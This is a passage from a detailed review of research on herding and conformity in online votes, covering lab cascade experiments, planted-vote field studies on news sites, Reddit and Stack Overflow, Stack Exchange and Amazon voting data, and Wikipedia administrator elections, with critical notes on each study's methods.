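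Drehmann and colleagues used longer sequences, which may explain part of the difference from Anderson and Holt's 73%. When no earlier choice looked like an obvious mistake, 74% of their participants followed a cascade. Once someone had broken the pattern, later participants seemed unsure how to interpret the earlier choices. Comment votes contain many such breaks, because some readers like almost anything and others vote by accident.

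*Do we follow others when we should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 studies with the standard design and similarly found that people tend to give their private information too much weight and other people's choices too little. This counts against the idea that a few early votes easily lead everyone else to vote the same way. It also means that real votes usually contain more independent information than perfectly rational votes would.

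But that bias may depend on the experiment. In *Information choice in a social learning experiment* (Duffy, Hopkins and colleagues, 2019), participants had to choose between seeing a private signal and seeing earlier guesses. In theory, the first three people should take the signal and the fourth should look at the guesses. Most participants switched to the guesses at the third position, one position too early. They appeared to overlook that the first two guesses might contradict each other and so give them no information.

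Duffy and colleagues argued that the standard design makes people more likely to err towards their own signals, because following others is usually the best choice after the first few turns. Their own design allowed errors in both directions, and the bias reversed. They also describe earlier experiments in which either private signals or information about others' choices cost money, while the other was free. People bought too much of whichever kind they had to pay for. It seems unwise to infer a general human tendency to follow or resist others from any of these designs.

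Duffy and colleagues found that people who guessed second chose the private signal more often when two others would guess after them than when they were last, which suggests that an audience matters. Forum voters also have an audience, since later readers will see the score. This could be a reason to vote independently, although voters would have to think of their vote as information for others.

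None of this shows whether people like agreement for its own sake. An experiment by Goeree and Yariv (2015), which Duffy and colleagues summarise, comes closer. Participants could take an informative private signal or look at the choices of people who had never seen a signal. Those choices contained no information about the right answer, but about a third of participants chose to look at them. Goeree and Yariv took this as evidence that herding may be a rule of thumb for many people. As Duffy and colleagues point out, this design counted any mistake as an interest in the crowd, so confusion probably accounts for some of that third. Still, the result is better evidence than an ordinary cascade that people are drawn to follow others even when they aren't paid to conform.

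Seeing earlier votes can also improve decisions. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* compared mock juries that voted in turn with juries that voted all at once. Jurors voting in turn were more likely to vote guilty, whatever their private signal. Their juries still reached correct verdicts more often, because the other juries wrongly acquitted many defendants.

### Forecasting other people's tastes

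Urn experiments have a correct answer, but readers often vote on whether they enjoyed something. The *Planet Money* test with animal videos is closer to Keynes's contest in this respect. NPR's *Ranking Cute Animals* (2011) reports about 12,000 participants. The economics blog Twenty Cent Paradigms (2011) gives the full results for the group that chose its own favourites.

| Animal | Which is cutest? | Which will others find cutest? |
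|---|---|---|
| Kitten | 50% | 75.7% |
| Slow loris | 27% | 14.7% |
| Baby polar bear | 23% | 9.6% |

If the groups had similar tastes, at least a quarter of the second group named the kitten without preferring it, or about half of those who preferred another animal. Marla Wood, a listener from Colorado, thought the loris was cutest but chose the kitten because she expected others to choose it.

All three animals ranked in the same order in the forecasts, but the kitten's share rose from slightly less than twice the loris's to about five times the loris's. Almost a quarter of forecasters picked an animal that didn't win.

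The second group had to guess what others liked, but not what other forecasters would say, so the test didn't reach Keynes's third degree. Because the organisers told this group to forecast, its answers show that many people can set their own taste aside when asked, but don't show that people do so unprompted when they see a voting button.

Other experiments added pressure to agree. *The Friendship Paradox and Systematic Biases in Perceptions and Social Norms* (2016) describes one in which 36 people with different favourite colours tried to settle on a single colour. In 27 runs, most participants favoured one colour, but a small, well-connected minority favoured the other. The group reached agreement 24 times, always on the minority's colour. Because so many participants were connected to the minority, they saw its choices more often than its size warranted. A forum score counts all votes,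 so voters are less likely to overestimate a well-connected minority, but they could still wrongly assume that the few readers who vote represent the rest.

*Social Change and the Conformity Trap* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2017) studied groups whose preferences changed over time while the pressure to match the majority remained. The groups kept to their old behaviour even when everyone knew that almost nobody still wanted it. This is a real example of the equilibrium in which everyone votes against their own taste because everyone else does. A new comment has no old majority to preserve, so such a trap seems more likely to involve habits that carry over between comments, such as always voting up a famous author.

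Dvorak, Fischbacher and Schmelz (2020) studied conformity in knowledge questions, art preferences and a creative task. The prospect of punishment by others encouraged people to conform, while the prospect of reward encouraged them to differ. On forums with anonymous votes, these incentives apply mainly to commenters, who can gain or lose karma.

### Taste, pay and the choice not to vote

Cascades depend on readers learning something from earlier votes. Forty upvotes on an explanation of a tax rule may reasonably persuade an uncertain reader that it is correct, but someone who didn't laugh at a joke learns little about their own reaction from its upvotes. The urn experiments are therefore a better guide to votes on factual accuracy than to votes on enjoyment. A desire to match other voters could affect both.

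The effect of not paying people is less clear. Drehmann and colleagues offered very little money in the last phase of their experiment and found no significant change in behavior when only accuracy counted. But they also cite Anderson (2001), in which errors fell substantially when a correct answer earned $2 instead of nothing. Unpaid forum voters may be no more rational than paid participants, and quite possibly less so, but neither result suggests that they would start wanting to match others' votes. Drehmann and colleagues observed strong lock-in when they rewarded matching, which ordinary forums don't do. Callander's bandwagon theory also needs voters who want to back the winner, and these experiments give only weak evidence that unpaid people want this enough to vote against their own opinion.

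Laboratory participants also have to choose, whereas a forum reader can scroll past. Suppose a good comment and a bad one both start with two up votes, and 100 people then read each. If every reader has to vote and follows the cascade, both comments gain 100 votes and the ranking can't separate them. If readers instead stay silent when their own impression disagrees with the score, and impressions are right two times in three, the good comment gains about 67 votes and the bad one about 33. Every vote still agrees with the earlier ones, but the totals put the comments in the right order. If the bad comment has 200 readers, however, it also gains about 67 votes, and the totals no longer separate the two.

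## Field experiments that plant random votes

Later votes may agree with earlier ones because voters share the same taste. To rule out this explanation, experimenters give an artificial vote to randomly chosen new comments and leave the rest alone. The two groups are equally good on average, so if their final scores still differ after the experimenters subtract the artificial votes, those votes caused the difference.

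*Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, run on a news site similar to Reddit. According to MIT News, the researchers couldn't name the site for legal reasons. Over five months, they assigned 101,281 comments to three groups. They gave each comment in one group an up vote on creation, gave each comment in another a down vote, and added no vote to comments in the third.

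The first person to see a comment was 32% more likely to upvote it if it had a planted upvote. If 50 in every 1,000 first viewers would have upvoted a comment anyway, a planted upvote would raise that to 66. Final ratings were 25% higher on average, and comments with a planted upvote were 30% more likely to end up with a very high rating. *Meta*, a LessWrong post that quotes the paper, adds that later readers didn't downvote these comments significantly more or less often than the others, so downvotes didn't cancel the advantage.

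Planted down votes attracted more down votes, but also more up votes. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes the net effect as slightly positive but not statistically significant. To take invented numbers, an untouched comment might get 50 up votes and 10 down votes, for a score of 40, while one with a planted down vote might get 62 and 20, for a score of 42.

A voter who wants to match the crowd should respond to a planted down vote by voting down. Some people on this site did, but more responded by voting up, which doesn't fit the beauty-contest argument well. Target voting explains that response well, because someone who thinks a comment deserves a score of 1 will want to raise it from −1. But it can't explain why planted up votes led to more up votes, since a target voter has less reason to vote up a comment that is already closer to the score it deserves. The site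 probably had several kinds of voters.

### Changed votes or different voters

A planted vote could raise a score without changing how anybody votes, by bringing out more of the people who vote up nearly everything. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains how he and his coauthors tested for this. Because they observed the same users repeatedly and knew whether each one voted up, voted down or abstained, they could check whether planted votes changed who voted, or changed the proportion of up votes among users of the same type. The planted votes got more people to vote, but Taylor found little evidence that they brought out a different type of person. The proportion of up votes did change within some groups, and he concluded that changed opinions were at least part of the effect.

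The word "opinion" is slightly too strong here, because the experiment recorded only votes. Users who upvote more often after seeing a score of 1 may have come to like the comment more, but they may also be trusting the earlier voter's judgement or enjoying the agreement.

The effect also depended on the topic. It appeared in politics, culture and society, and business, but the experimenters couldn't detect it in economics, IT, fun or general news. If voters mainly used earlier votes as evidence of quality, the effect would seem likely to appear in IT, where readers can be unsure whether an answer is correct. But splitting the comments by topic leaves fewer in each group, so a small effect could easily go unnoticed. The economist Matthew Jackson told MIT News that the difference might come from how subjective or emotional a topic is, but that nobody yet knew.

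### Reddit

In *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), Glenski, Johnston and Weninger tried the same method on Reddit posts. Glenski and Weninger later added results for comments. From September 2013 to January 2014, a program selected the newest post on Reddit every two minutes and upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone, with equal probability. A second program did the same with the newest comment on the post at the top of the front page's list of rising posts. The programs cast their votes after a random delay of up to an hour and recorded the final scores four days later.

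Among 93,019 posts, a planted up vote raised the average score by 11.02% and a planted down vote lowered it by 5.15%. A planted up vote also made a post 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000 points, but a planted down vote didn't seem to affect that chance. For comments, a planted up vote had no significant effect on the average score, but a planted down vote lowered it by 37.4% and cut the chance of reaching 2,000 points by 46.6%.

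The paper puts the size of the comment experiment at 128,316 comments in its introduction but at 96,486 in its methods section and a table. The difference, 31,830, is exactly the number of comments that received a down vote, so the larger figure probably counts that group twice.

The unequal sizes of the three comment groups are a bigger worry. The program voted up 35,704 comments, voted down 31,830 and left 28,952 alone. With equal chances, each group should have had about 32,160, give or take a few hundred. Something other than the random draw seems to have affected which comments ended up in the data, and if so, the untouched comments may not be a fair comparison. The results for posts are safer to rely on, because those groups are as close in size as they should be.

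### Why a few comments can move the average

Most things on Reddit get almost no votes, and a few get thousands. Collins reports in *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* that posts with a planted up vote averaged a little over 32 points, an 11% increase that implies an average of about 29 for untouched posts. The median score was 2 for untouched posts, 2 for posts with a planted up vote, and 1 for posts with a planted down vote. The typical post gained nothing from the up vote, and the increase in the average came from posts that were already doing well.

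A few very high scores can change such averages a lot. In an imaginary set of 1,000 comments, ten score 1,000 points each and the other 990 score 1, so the average is about 11. If four of the ten had scored 1 instead, the average would be about 7. That 36% fall is roughly the size of the effect on Reddit comments, although only four scores changed. An experimenter who happened to have a few more high-scoring comments in one group than in another could mistake luck for an effect.

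Glenski and Weninger dealt with this partly by dropping the top 1% of scores. Planted up votes and down votes then both significantly affected posts, but only down votes significantly affected comments. However, the top 1% includes the items most people read.

They also used tests that compare the whole distribution of scores, so that an enormous score counts no more than any other high one. On these tests, planted up votes did make a small difference to comments. The share of comments below any given score differed between the groups by at most about 6 percentage points. With tens of thousands of comments, even a gap that small is highly significant, but the uneven groups could also have produced it. An up vote planted an hour after a comment appeared had no significant effect, whereas late votes affected posts about as much as early ones did.

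### The disagreement over down votes

| Experiment | Planted up vote | Planted down vote | Does a vote move the item? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues, comments | +25% | No significant change | No |
| Glenski and Weninger, posts | +11.02% | −5.15% | Yes |
| Glenski and Weninger, comments | No significant change | −37.4% | Yes |

The most likely explanation is how each site ordered its comments (last column). Readers can correct an unfair down vote only if they see the comment. Muchnik's site listed comments by recency, so a comment appeared in the same place whether its score was −1 or +1, and readers who thought a down vote unfair could respond. Reddit's default order favoured comments with a high proportion of up votes and displayed only the first 200. Glenski and Weninger suspected that in a long thread, one early down vote was enough to hide a comment from the readers who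 would have voted it back up.

Visibility could also explain why up votes did little for Reddit comments. The program chose new comments that were probably already among the first 200 or were replies to prominent comments, so they had more visibility to lose than to gain. Voting records also fit this explanation. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) estimates that an answer's chance of an up vote falls as it moves down the ranking.

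Still, nobody has tested the explanation directly. Glenski and Weninger didn't record where each comment stood on the page, and the 2015 paper had called the reason for the disagreement "unclear". The sites also differed in other ways. The site Muchnik studied had a network of friends, and the sociologist Duncan Watts thought friends corrected the down votes. Reddit had almost no such network. Glenski and colleagues looked for friendships there and found that more than 99.9% of comments replied to someone the commenter had never replied to before.

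*Meta* inferred that the bias must be more severe on sites that sort by score, because a vote there moves the comment as well as influencing readers. The inference is reasonable, but the results for up votes point the other way. The effect was 25% on the site that didn't sort and 11% or nothing on Reddit. Watts wondered whether the first site was just unusually positive, and on this evidence he may have been right.

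### Newer experiments

*Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Between June and October 2022, the researchers gave one or two anonymous upvotes to 6,719 new questions and left another 16,137 alone. They mainly wanted to know whether encouragement keeps people active on the site, but also measured what happened to the questions.

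After four weeks, the untouched questions averaged 75 views, and those with planted votes averaged about 12 more. Questions with planted votes were also 9 percentage points more likely to have received a new answer. But excluding the planted votes, the estimated difference in votes was −0.009 per question, which is indistinguishable from zero.

This is the closest thing to a recent replication, and it appears not to have reproduced the herding, though there are some reasons for caution.

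- Questions on Stack Overflow get very few votes. The untouched ones gained an average of 0.07 points in four weeks. An increase of a quarter, as on Muchnik's site, would be less than 0.02 points, and the experiment wasn't precise enough to detect a difference that small.
- Users need 15 reputation points before they can vote up, so many of the extra visitors may have been unable to.
- About a third of the questions dropped out, mostly through deletion, and the untouched group lost more than the group with two planted votes. If people tend to delete bad questions, the remaining untouched ones would look a little too good, and this could hide a small effect.
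- Another table in the paper gives questions with planted votes 0.218 more votes than the others. If that figure includes the planted votes, it should be at least 1, and if it leaves them out, it contradicts the finding of no difference.

Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, gave Reddit users symbolic awards instead of votes, some from accounts that looked human and some from apparent bots. The awards encouraged people to talk to each other directly, but the researchers took their results to suggest that users might be fairly resistant to simple manipulation. An award is a message to the writer, so the experiment is only loosely relevant to how readers vote.

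Researchers have also tried to reproduce the effect with AI models as the readers. In *Bias Cascade* (2026), twelve simulated readers voted in turn on a comment about longer library hours. All twelve voted up, whether the comment started at −1, 0 or +1. In *OASIS* (2024), a simulation of Reddit, herding appeared only after planted dislikes and only with large numbers of agents, which is close to the opposite of what Muchnik and his coauthors found in people. Neither simulation seems a good substitute for real readers.

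### Favourable and critical first comments

A much smaller experiment tested whether a comment, rather than a planted vote, could influence later votes. In 2012 a LessWrong user called Grognor noticed that a surprising number of the site's highest-scoring articles had a first comment beginning with "Upvoted", and suspected that these comments were causing more upvotes. Another user pointed out that a good article would produce both the comment and the votes. In *LW anchoring experiment*, Gwern used coin flips to try to find out which explanation was right.

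Gwern created a second account, Rhwawn. Whenever Gwern or one of several volunteers published a post, its author flipped a coin and used that account to leave a comment beginning with either "Upvoted" or "Downvoted", followed by a stock reason such as "not enough math" or "just enough math". Rhwawn didn't actually vote on these posts. Gwern recorded each post's karma a month later. The experiment was planned to run for a year, but Gwern lost interest and stopped after 17 posts.

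| First comment | Posts | Mean karma | Median karma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 8 | 44 | 35.5 |
| Favourable, without the most popular post | 7 | 33 | 22 |
| Critical | 9 | 21 | 19 |

The gap no longer looks large without one very popular post, which scored 120; the medians are then 22 and 19. A rank-based test gives a p-value of 0.11 with that post and 0.20 without it, so differences this big would be fairly common even if the comments had no effect.

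Gwern also fitted a Poisson model, which made the evidence for an effect look overwhelming, with a p-value of about two in a million even without the popular post. But a Poisson model assumes that the variance of the scores is about equal to their mean, and for the posts with favourable comments, the mean was 44 and the variance was nearly 1,300. Posts differ in quality far more than the model allows, so under the model those differences look like effects of the comments. The rank-based test is therefore the more trustworthy one. Gwern leaned towards there being some effect, because so small a sample could reach significance only if the effect were enormous, but accepted that there might be none.

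The favourable comments ended up with an average karma of about −0.3 and the critical ones with about −6.4. LessWrong was hiding low-scoring comments at the time, so many later readers may never have seen the criticism. Those who did see it seem to have been more inclined to downvote it than to be swayed by it.

Larger experiments with first comments don't offer much support either. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* reports a trial that influenced which reviewer opened the discussion of papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020. This changed whether discussions tended to open with a favourable or an unfavourable opinion, but had no significant effect on how many papers the conference accepted. Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, randomly placed supportive or opposing comments under a racial justice organisation's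 Facebook posts, which reached about a million users. Supportive comments had little effect, but opposing ones increased reactions, comments and clicks by 15% to 43%, presumably because people like to argue. If critical comments have the same effect on a forum, they could bring in more votes in both directions, as the planted down votes did in Muchnik's experiment.

### Why later voters followed

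On at least two sites, early votes caused later ones. On Reddit, the exposure effect may fully explain this, and Glenski and Weninger thought it largely did, at least for posts. On Muchnik's site, a vote didn't change a comment's position, but readers could still have used the score to decide which comments were worth reading.

If some voters did respond to the score itself, they may have been trying to judge quality or trying to match the crowd. Either way, one vote is weak evidence. Suppose, as before, that some comments appeal to 80% of readers and the rest to 20%, and that three in four are of the popular kind. A reader who dislikes a comment should estimate a 43% chance that it is popular, rising to 75% after seeing one up vote. A voter who only wants to judge the comment correctly will then switch from down to up. A voter who wants to match the majority but also values sincerity will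 switch only if matching is worth more than twice as much to them as sincerity. If only half of all comments are popular, the up vote raises the estimate to just 50%, and a voter who values sincerity at all won't switch, however much they want to match the majority.

A single planted vote ought to move people who treat votes as evidence more easily than people who want to be on the winning side. That makes an information cascade a somewhat better explanation of the 32% than a beauty contest, though a vaguer explanation, that a positive score puts readers in a better mood, fits just as well. The people affected may also be few and unusual. Glenski and colleagues guessed that only 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they see, and when so few people vote, a few extra voters can produce a large percentage increase.

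None of these experimenters asked the later voters what they thought of the comments or what they expected others to think. In the chat that led to Gwern's experiment, a participant named ksotala admitted to sometimes wanting to upvote something because others already had, but said this usually didn't arise because ksotala tended to decide before reading the comments.

The experiments give more evidence about whether the ranking suffers. The comments chosen for planted votes were no better than the rest, so every extra point they gained was an error in the ranking. On Reddit, the error averaged about 3 points per post, while half of all posts scored 2 or less and a few scored thousands. An error of that size will often swap two posts with similar scores but will rarely turn a low-scoring post into a high-scoring one. It does matter at the very top, where a planted vote made a score of 2,000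 noticeably more likely. Real first votes should do less damage than planted ones because they usually come from someone who has read the comment, so later voters who follow them are at least following an opinion.

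## Voting records from forums and review sites

Few sites let researchers plant votes, but several publish records of millions of ordinary ones. In these records, early up votes can predict later ones without influencing them, because good comments attract both. Suppose, as before, that half of all comments appeal to 80% of readers and the other half to 20%, and that nobody can see anyone else's vote. Voters will still appear to be herding, because the second vote will be an up vote 68% of the time after a first up vote but only 32% of the time after a first down vote.

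Votes are often the only measure of quality researchers have, so they can't easily compare comments of equal quality. Some have therefore looked for cases where luck changed a comment's early score or its place on the page, or where the same text appeared twice. On Reddit, for instance, people sometimes submit a link that someone else has already posted. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) cites an earlier study by Gilbert, which found that voters had overlooked 52% of the most popular links the first time someone submitted them. A catchier title may have helped the same link do better later, but most likely hardly anyone saw the first submission (the exposure effect).

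### Early votes and reputation on Stack Exchange

Dev and colleagues analysed 1.9 million answers on three Stack Exchange sites, which cover English, mathematics and technology (Super User). By default, each site lists the answers to a question in order of score.

Their method, called instrumental variables, is common in economics. For example, graduates earn more than other people, but perhaps they would have earned more anyway, without a degree. Living near a college makes people more likely to attend one and shouldn't otherwise affect their pay. If people who live near a college also earn more, the extra education is probably the reason.

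Dev and colleagues used the arrival time of an answer in the same way. An early answer has longer to collect votes before most of the voting happens. Suppose early answers are two votes ahead of late ones at the end of this first period, and gain one more vote than late ones afterwards. If the head start is the only reason for the later difference, each early vote brings in half a vote later.

Early votes also move an answer up the page, so separating the effect of the votes from the effect of position requires two measures of how early an answer was posted. Dev and colleagues used the time since the question was posted and the order in which the answers arrived. These can differ, because the second answer to a question may come after ten minutes or after a month. The table gives their estimates with the early period defined as the first 5% of all votes on a question's answers. The "simple"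 columns come from an ordinary regression, which doesn't adjust for answer quality.

| Site | Early votes, simple | Early votes, instruments | Position, simple | Position, instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Super User | 1.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.21 |

About half of the apparent effect of early votes disappears when instrumental variables are used, presumably because that half reflected the quality of the answers. The remaining half is hard to reconcile with widespread target voting, which would have the opposite effect. It could equally well come from an information cascade or from a wish to match the crowd. It could also come from readers using scores to decide which answers to read, since the estimate controls for an answer's position but not for the attention it gets.

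When Dev and colleagues extended the early period to 30% of the votes, the effect shrank on all three sites, falling from 0.44 to 0.29 on the English site. They took this to mean that the first few votes matter most. But a longer early period also leaves fewer later votes to influence, which might explain some of the decline.

The position estimates are more doubtful. Dev and colleagues interpret them as an advantage for answers near the top. But in their worked example the top answer has position 1, so a positive estimate should mean that answers further down gained more votes. They may have reversed the scale before the calculation, or the estimates may partly reflect the question's popularity. An answer can be fifth only if the question has at least five answers, and such questions probably attract more voters. Dev and colleagues allowed for a question's popularity when they studied reputation,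 but not when they studied position. The same problem could affect the estimates for early votes.

To study how reputation affects votes, Dev and colleagues used differences in the popularity of the questions that authors had answered before. Authors who answered popular questions will have collected more votes and badges than equally able authors who answered obscure ones. The estimated effect of gold badges, the rarest kind, was 1.6 to 2.2 times as large as in a simple regression. On the mathematics site, by their estimate, an author's first gold badge would raise an answer's score from 3 points to about 3.5. The effect was twice as large on the English site, where it may be harder to tell whether an answer is right.

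They describe the effect of the reputation score itself as small, but it looks small partly because they measured reputation in logarithms. By the same formula, that 3-point answer would score about 5 if its author had 10,000 reputation points rather than none. I would not rely heavily on any of these estimates.

The estimate for gold badges on the mathematics site ranged from 0.15 to 0.26 depending on how Dev and colleagues measured the popularity of past questions, though good instruments should give roughly the same estimate. The results also don't show why badges work. Voters may take a badge as evidence of skill, or use it to guess how others will vote.

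### When the order changed but the scores did not

In August 2009, Stack Exchange stopped listing answers with equal scores oldest first and began ordering them randomly. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, used this change to measure the effect of position alone. They studied tied answers on Stack Overflow, with about 200,000 votes from before the change and 2.8 million from after it. Older answers may differ in quality from newer ones, but that was equally true before and after the change. If the older answer's share of the votes fell, it was probably because it was no longer guaranteed to appear above the newer one.

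They found that even a slightly higher position could raise an answer's chance of getting the vote by up to 30%, and that the advantage grew with the number of answers. This favours the exposure effect, because the two answers had equal scores and a voter who wanted to match the crowd could learn nothing from comparing the scores, though some may have assumed the upper answer was more popular.

The same researchers also paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to pick the most correct answer to questions from a Stack Exchange site for English learners. Each question came with two or eight answers in random order. Some workers also saw invented scores, which they believed came from earlier workers' choices, with the answers sorted by score. When scores were visible, workers chose from the top half of the list 68% of the time with eight answers and 58% with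 two. If position made no difference, both figures would be 50%.

Without scores, workers still favoured the top of a list of eight, but with only two answers they more often chose the second. Burghardt and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. They concluded that the size of the score hardly mattered once they allowed for position, although showing scores made people more likely to choose from the top. Perhaps workers mostly went by rank, and trusted it more when they knew what it was based on. In similar experiments summarised by Dev and colleagues, social signals affected an item's popularity about half as much as its position did.

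The workers saw answers in an arbitrary order, while Stack Exchange users should have seen the better ones near the top. Yet both groups' choices depended on position in much the same way. Burghardt and colleagues took this as a sign that position often matters more than quality. The comparison may be a little unfair to Stack Exchange users, since a worker paid 50 cents for ten questions probably reads less carefully than a volunteer who cares about the topic.

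*The Myopia of Crowds* (Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, 2016) used records of 23 million votes from 250 Stack Exchange communities to examine which features of an answer best predicted the next vote. The best predictors were the answer's place on the page and its share of all the words written in reply to the question. Both became more important as the number of answers rose from 2 to 20. The number of words by itself had a slightly negative effect, so answers with a larger share of the words seem to have benefited from taking up more of the screen than the others, rather than from being more informative.

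Both predictors again support the exposure effect, but the evidence is weaker because nothing was randomized. People who vote after many answers have arrived may be less careful than those who vote early. The study also found little role for the author's reputation, which is hard to reconcile with Dev and colleagues' findings on badges.

One result does suggest that voters defer to the person who asked the question. The asker can mark one answer as accepted, and voters were more likely to choose that answer after the asker accepted it than before, although its quality hadn't changed. The asker usually knows whether the answer solved the problem, so acceptance is evidence of quality, and voters who rely on it are behaving more like people in an information cascade than like entrants in a beauty contest.

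Acceptance also creates a problem for Dev and colleagues' instruments. Askers tend to prefer the first answer they receive, so an early answer could gain later votes because the asker accepted it rather than because of its early score. Their list of variables doesn't include acceptance.

### Agreement and helpfulness on Amazon

Amazon asks readers whether a review was helpful and shows how many said yes. For *How Opinions are Received by Online Communities* (2009), Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Kossinets and colleagues collected more than 4 million Amazon book reviews and concentrated on the million or so with at least ten helpfulness votes. They studied the proportion of voters who found each review helpful. This proportion depends less on exposure than a vote total does, because doubling a review's readers should roughly double both its yes and no votes.

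The further a review's star rating was from the book's average rating, the fewer voters found it helpful. Conformity could explain this pattern, but so could people approving of reviews they agree with, because opinions of most books cluster around the average. Books that divide their readers make it possible to distinguish the two explanations. An example would be a book that 60% of readers would give five stars and 40% would give one, for an average of 3.4.

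| Review | Voters approve of reviews they agree with | Voters approve of reviews near the average | Voters match the majority of other voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five stars | 60% say helpful | Middling | Nearly all say helpful |
| Three stars | Hardly any | Highest | Hardly any |
| One star | 40% | Lowest | Hardly any |

The real votes looked most like the first column. When readers largely agreed about a book, reviews close to the average did best. When ratings varied widely, reviews on either side of the average did better than those in the middle, and favourable reviews did somewhat better than critical ones. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues proved that two camps of voters would produce this change from one peak to two as their opinions moved apart.

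The second column is the conformity theory the study tested. The third is closer to Keynes's contest. If voters on a divided book know which camp is larger and want to match it, those in the smaller camp should abandon the reviews they agree with. The second peak suggests that many didn't. The evidence therefore favours sincere voting over matching, though voters who couldn't tell which camp was larger might have voted the same way.

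Reviewers with unusual opinions may just have written worse reviews. To test this, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues looked for reviews that people had copied from one product to another, and found 8,313 pairs in which at least 70% of the sentences were nearly identical. In one pair, a reviewer complained that a set of songs for learning Chinese caused a splitting headache, and the same complaint appeared under the Korean version. 26 of 30 voters found the first review helpful, but only 7 of 11 found the second helpful.

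Across all pairs, the average difference was close to zero. But when one copy's rating was much further from its product's average than the other's, the copy closer to the average generally did better. So the quality of the writing can't be the whole explanation, though it might still be part of it, because a copied review may suit one book better than another. For example, a reviewer could use the same text to praise a book about the dangers of global warming and to attack a book that favours the oil industry.

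The researchers found similar patterns on Amazon's British, German and Japanese sites, except that in Japan, critical reviews of divisive products were rated more helpful than favourable ones. The votes are undated, so they can't show whether later voters followed earlier ones. But they do show a way for rankings to go wrong without any conformity. If voters mark a review as helpful because they share its opinion, the top reviews will be the ones the larger camp agrees with, not necessarily the ones that help people decide what to buy.

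### Voting against a review's rank

Amazon's voters also seem to take a review's current rank into account. In *Was this review helpful to you?* (2014), Sipos, Ghosh and Joachims found that reviews received more votes when they were ranked wrongly. Votes were more positive for reviews ranked lower than they deserved and more negative for those ranked too high.

This is target voting, with a rank as the target instead of a score. A beauty-contest voter should do the opposite, because a high rank signals that the crowd approves. The exposure effect can't explain it either, since a review that ranks too low should get fewer votes. Similarly, some users of the news site that Muchnik studied voted up comments that had received a planted down vote.

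Chance could produce part of this pattern. Two reviews might each be helpful to 70% of readers, but by luck nine of the first ten voters like one and only five of the first ten like the other, so the first ranks higher. If 70% of the later votes on each are positive, the first review's score will fall and the second's will rise, as if voters were correcting the ranking, even if nobody paid attention to rank. Luck doesn't so easily explain why misplaced reviews attracted more votes in total, so that finding is the stronger evidence for target voting.

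### Written reasons in Wikipedia elections

Wikipedia's elections for administrators are unusual because voters write down their reasons. Editors vote publicly, under their usernames, for about a week. A senior user called a bureaucrat then decides whether the candidate has broad enough support to gain extra powers over the site. *Endorsement Without New Evidence* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 198,275 votes from 4,003 of these elections between 2003 and 2013.

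Nothing is sorted by score within an election, so the exposure effect shouldn't matter much. But voters who sign their names also have a reputation to protect, which makes such elections a good place to look for bandwagons.

To measure how much each voter added to the discussion, Chen and colleagues used a program to score the reason given with each vote. Half of the reasons were no longer than about 14 words. The program gave points for strong feeling, confidence, specific details and references to evidence, such as links to a candidate's edits. It subtracted points for deferential phrases such as "per nom" ("for the reasons the nominator gave"). It then compared the result with the normal score for a reason of that length attached to that kind of vote. Chen and colleagues call the shortfall vote–text divergence. "Support per nom" has a high divergence, while a short note that mentions the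 candidate's five years of work on a particular backlog has a low one.

Later voters gave less substantial reasons. Divergence rose by 0.33 from the first voter in an election to the last, and by 0.45 after the researchers adjusted for differences between voters and between elections, so the rise was not just due to lazier people voting late. But the change was quite small. Deferential language increased by 0.12 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a typical reason from the 50th to the 55th percentile, and references to evidence fell by 0.08 standard deviations.

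Divergence rose by 0.25 in landslides and by 0.45 in contested elections, and votes cast when a candidate was comfortably above the usual threshold came with slightly more substance. Both results count against a simple bandwagon. The incentive to back the winner, b(2p − 1) in the earlier notation, is strongest when the winner is obvious, so a bandwagon should make reasons thin out fastest in one-sided elections. The results also count against a cascade based on the vote count, which should strengthen with the lead too.

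They don't rule out either one. In a landslide, the first few voters may already have little to say beyond agreeing with the nominator, so later reasons have less room to get thinner.

The amount that earlier voters had written predicted deference much better than the size of the lead did. When Chen and colleagues controlled for it, the effect of arriving late fell from 0.33 to 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Earlier deference didn't make later voters more deferential, as it would have if people were copying each other's habits. The simplest interpretation is that late voters wrote "per above" because someone above had already made the point.

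The pattern was strongest among people on the edge of the community, who had voted alongside fewer of its active members. Chen and colleagues suggest that these voters have less reason to make the effort. They may also know less about the candidate.

Nobody has yet checked the program's scores against human readings, although the researchers have released a sample of 1,387 comments for this purpose. The check matters because people can write the same words after very different amounts of work. "Support, no concerns after review" might come from an editor who spent an hour on the candidate's record or from one who never opened it. Even perfect scores would measure only what people wrote. A voter who writes that they are deferring to others may have reached the same conclusion alone, in which case the vote is sincere.

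The study therefore gives little support to matching, and none to target voting, which it wasn't designed to detect. Its results are closest to a cascade, except that voters rely on other people's evidence rather than their votes. That is less likely to go wrong, because anyone can check the evidence. But 80 votes of support may still rest on far fewer than 80 separate examinations of the candidate. On an ordinary forum, most voters write nothing, so readers can't tell how many votes rest on a separate examination.

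Among 1,902 winning candidates for administrator, those whose supporters and opponents had written less of substance were about as active afterwards as the others, and no more likely to lose their powers for misconduct. If anything, they stayed in the role slightly longer. Candidates who only just passed were also no worse on these measures. But activity and length of service are crude measures of quality, since an administrator who made many poor decisions over many years could score well on both.

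## What voters and commenters say they do

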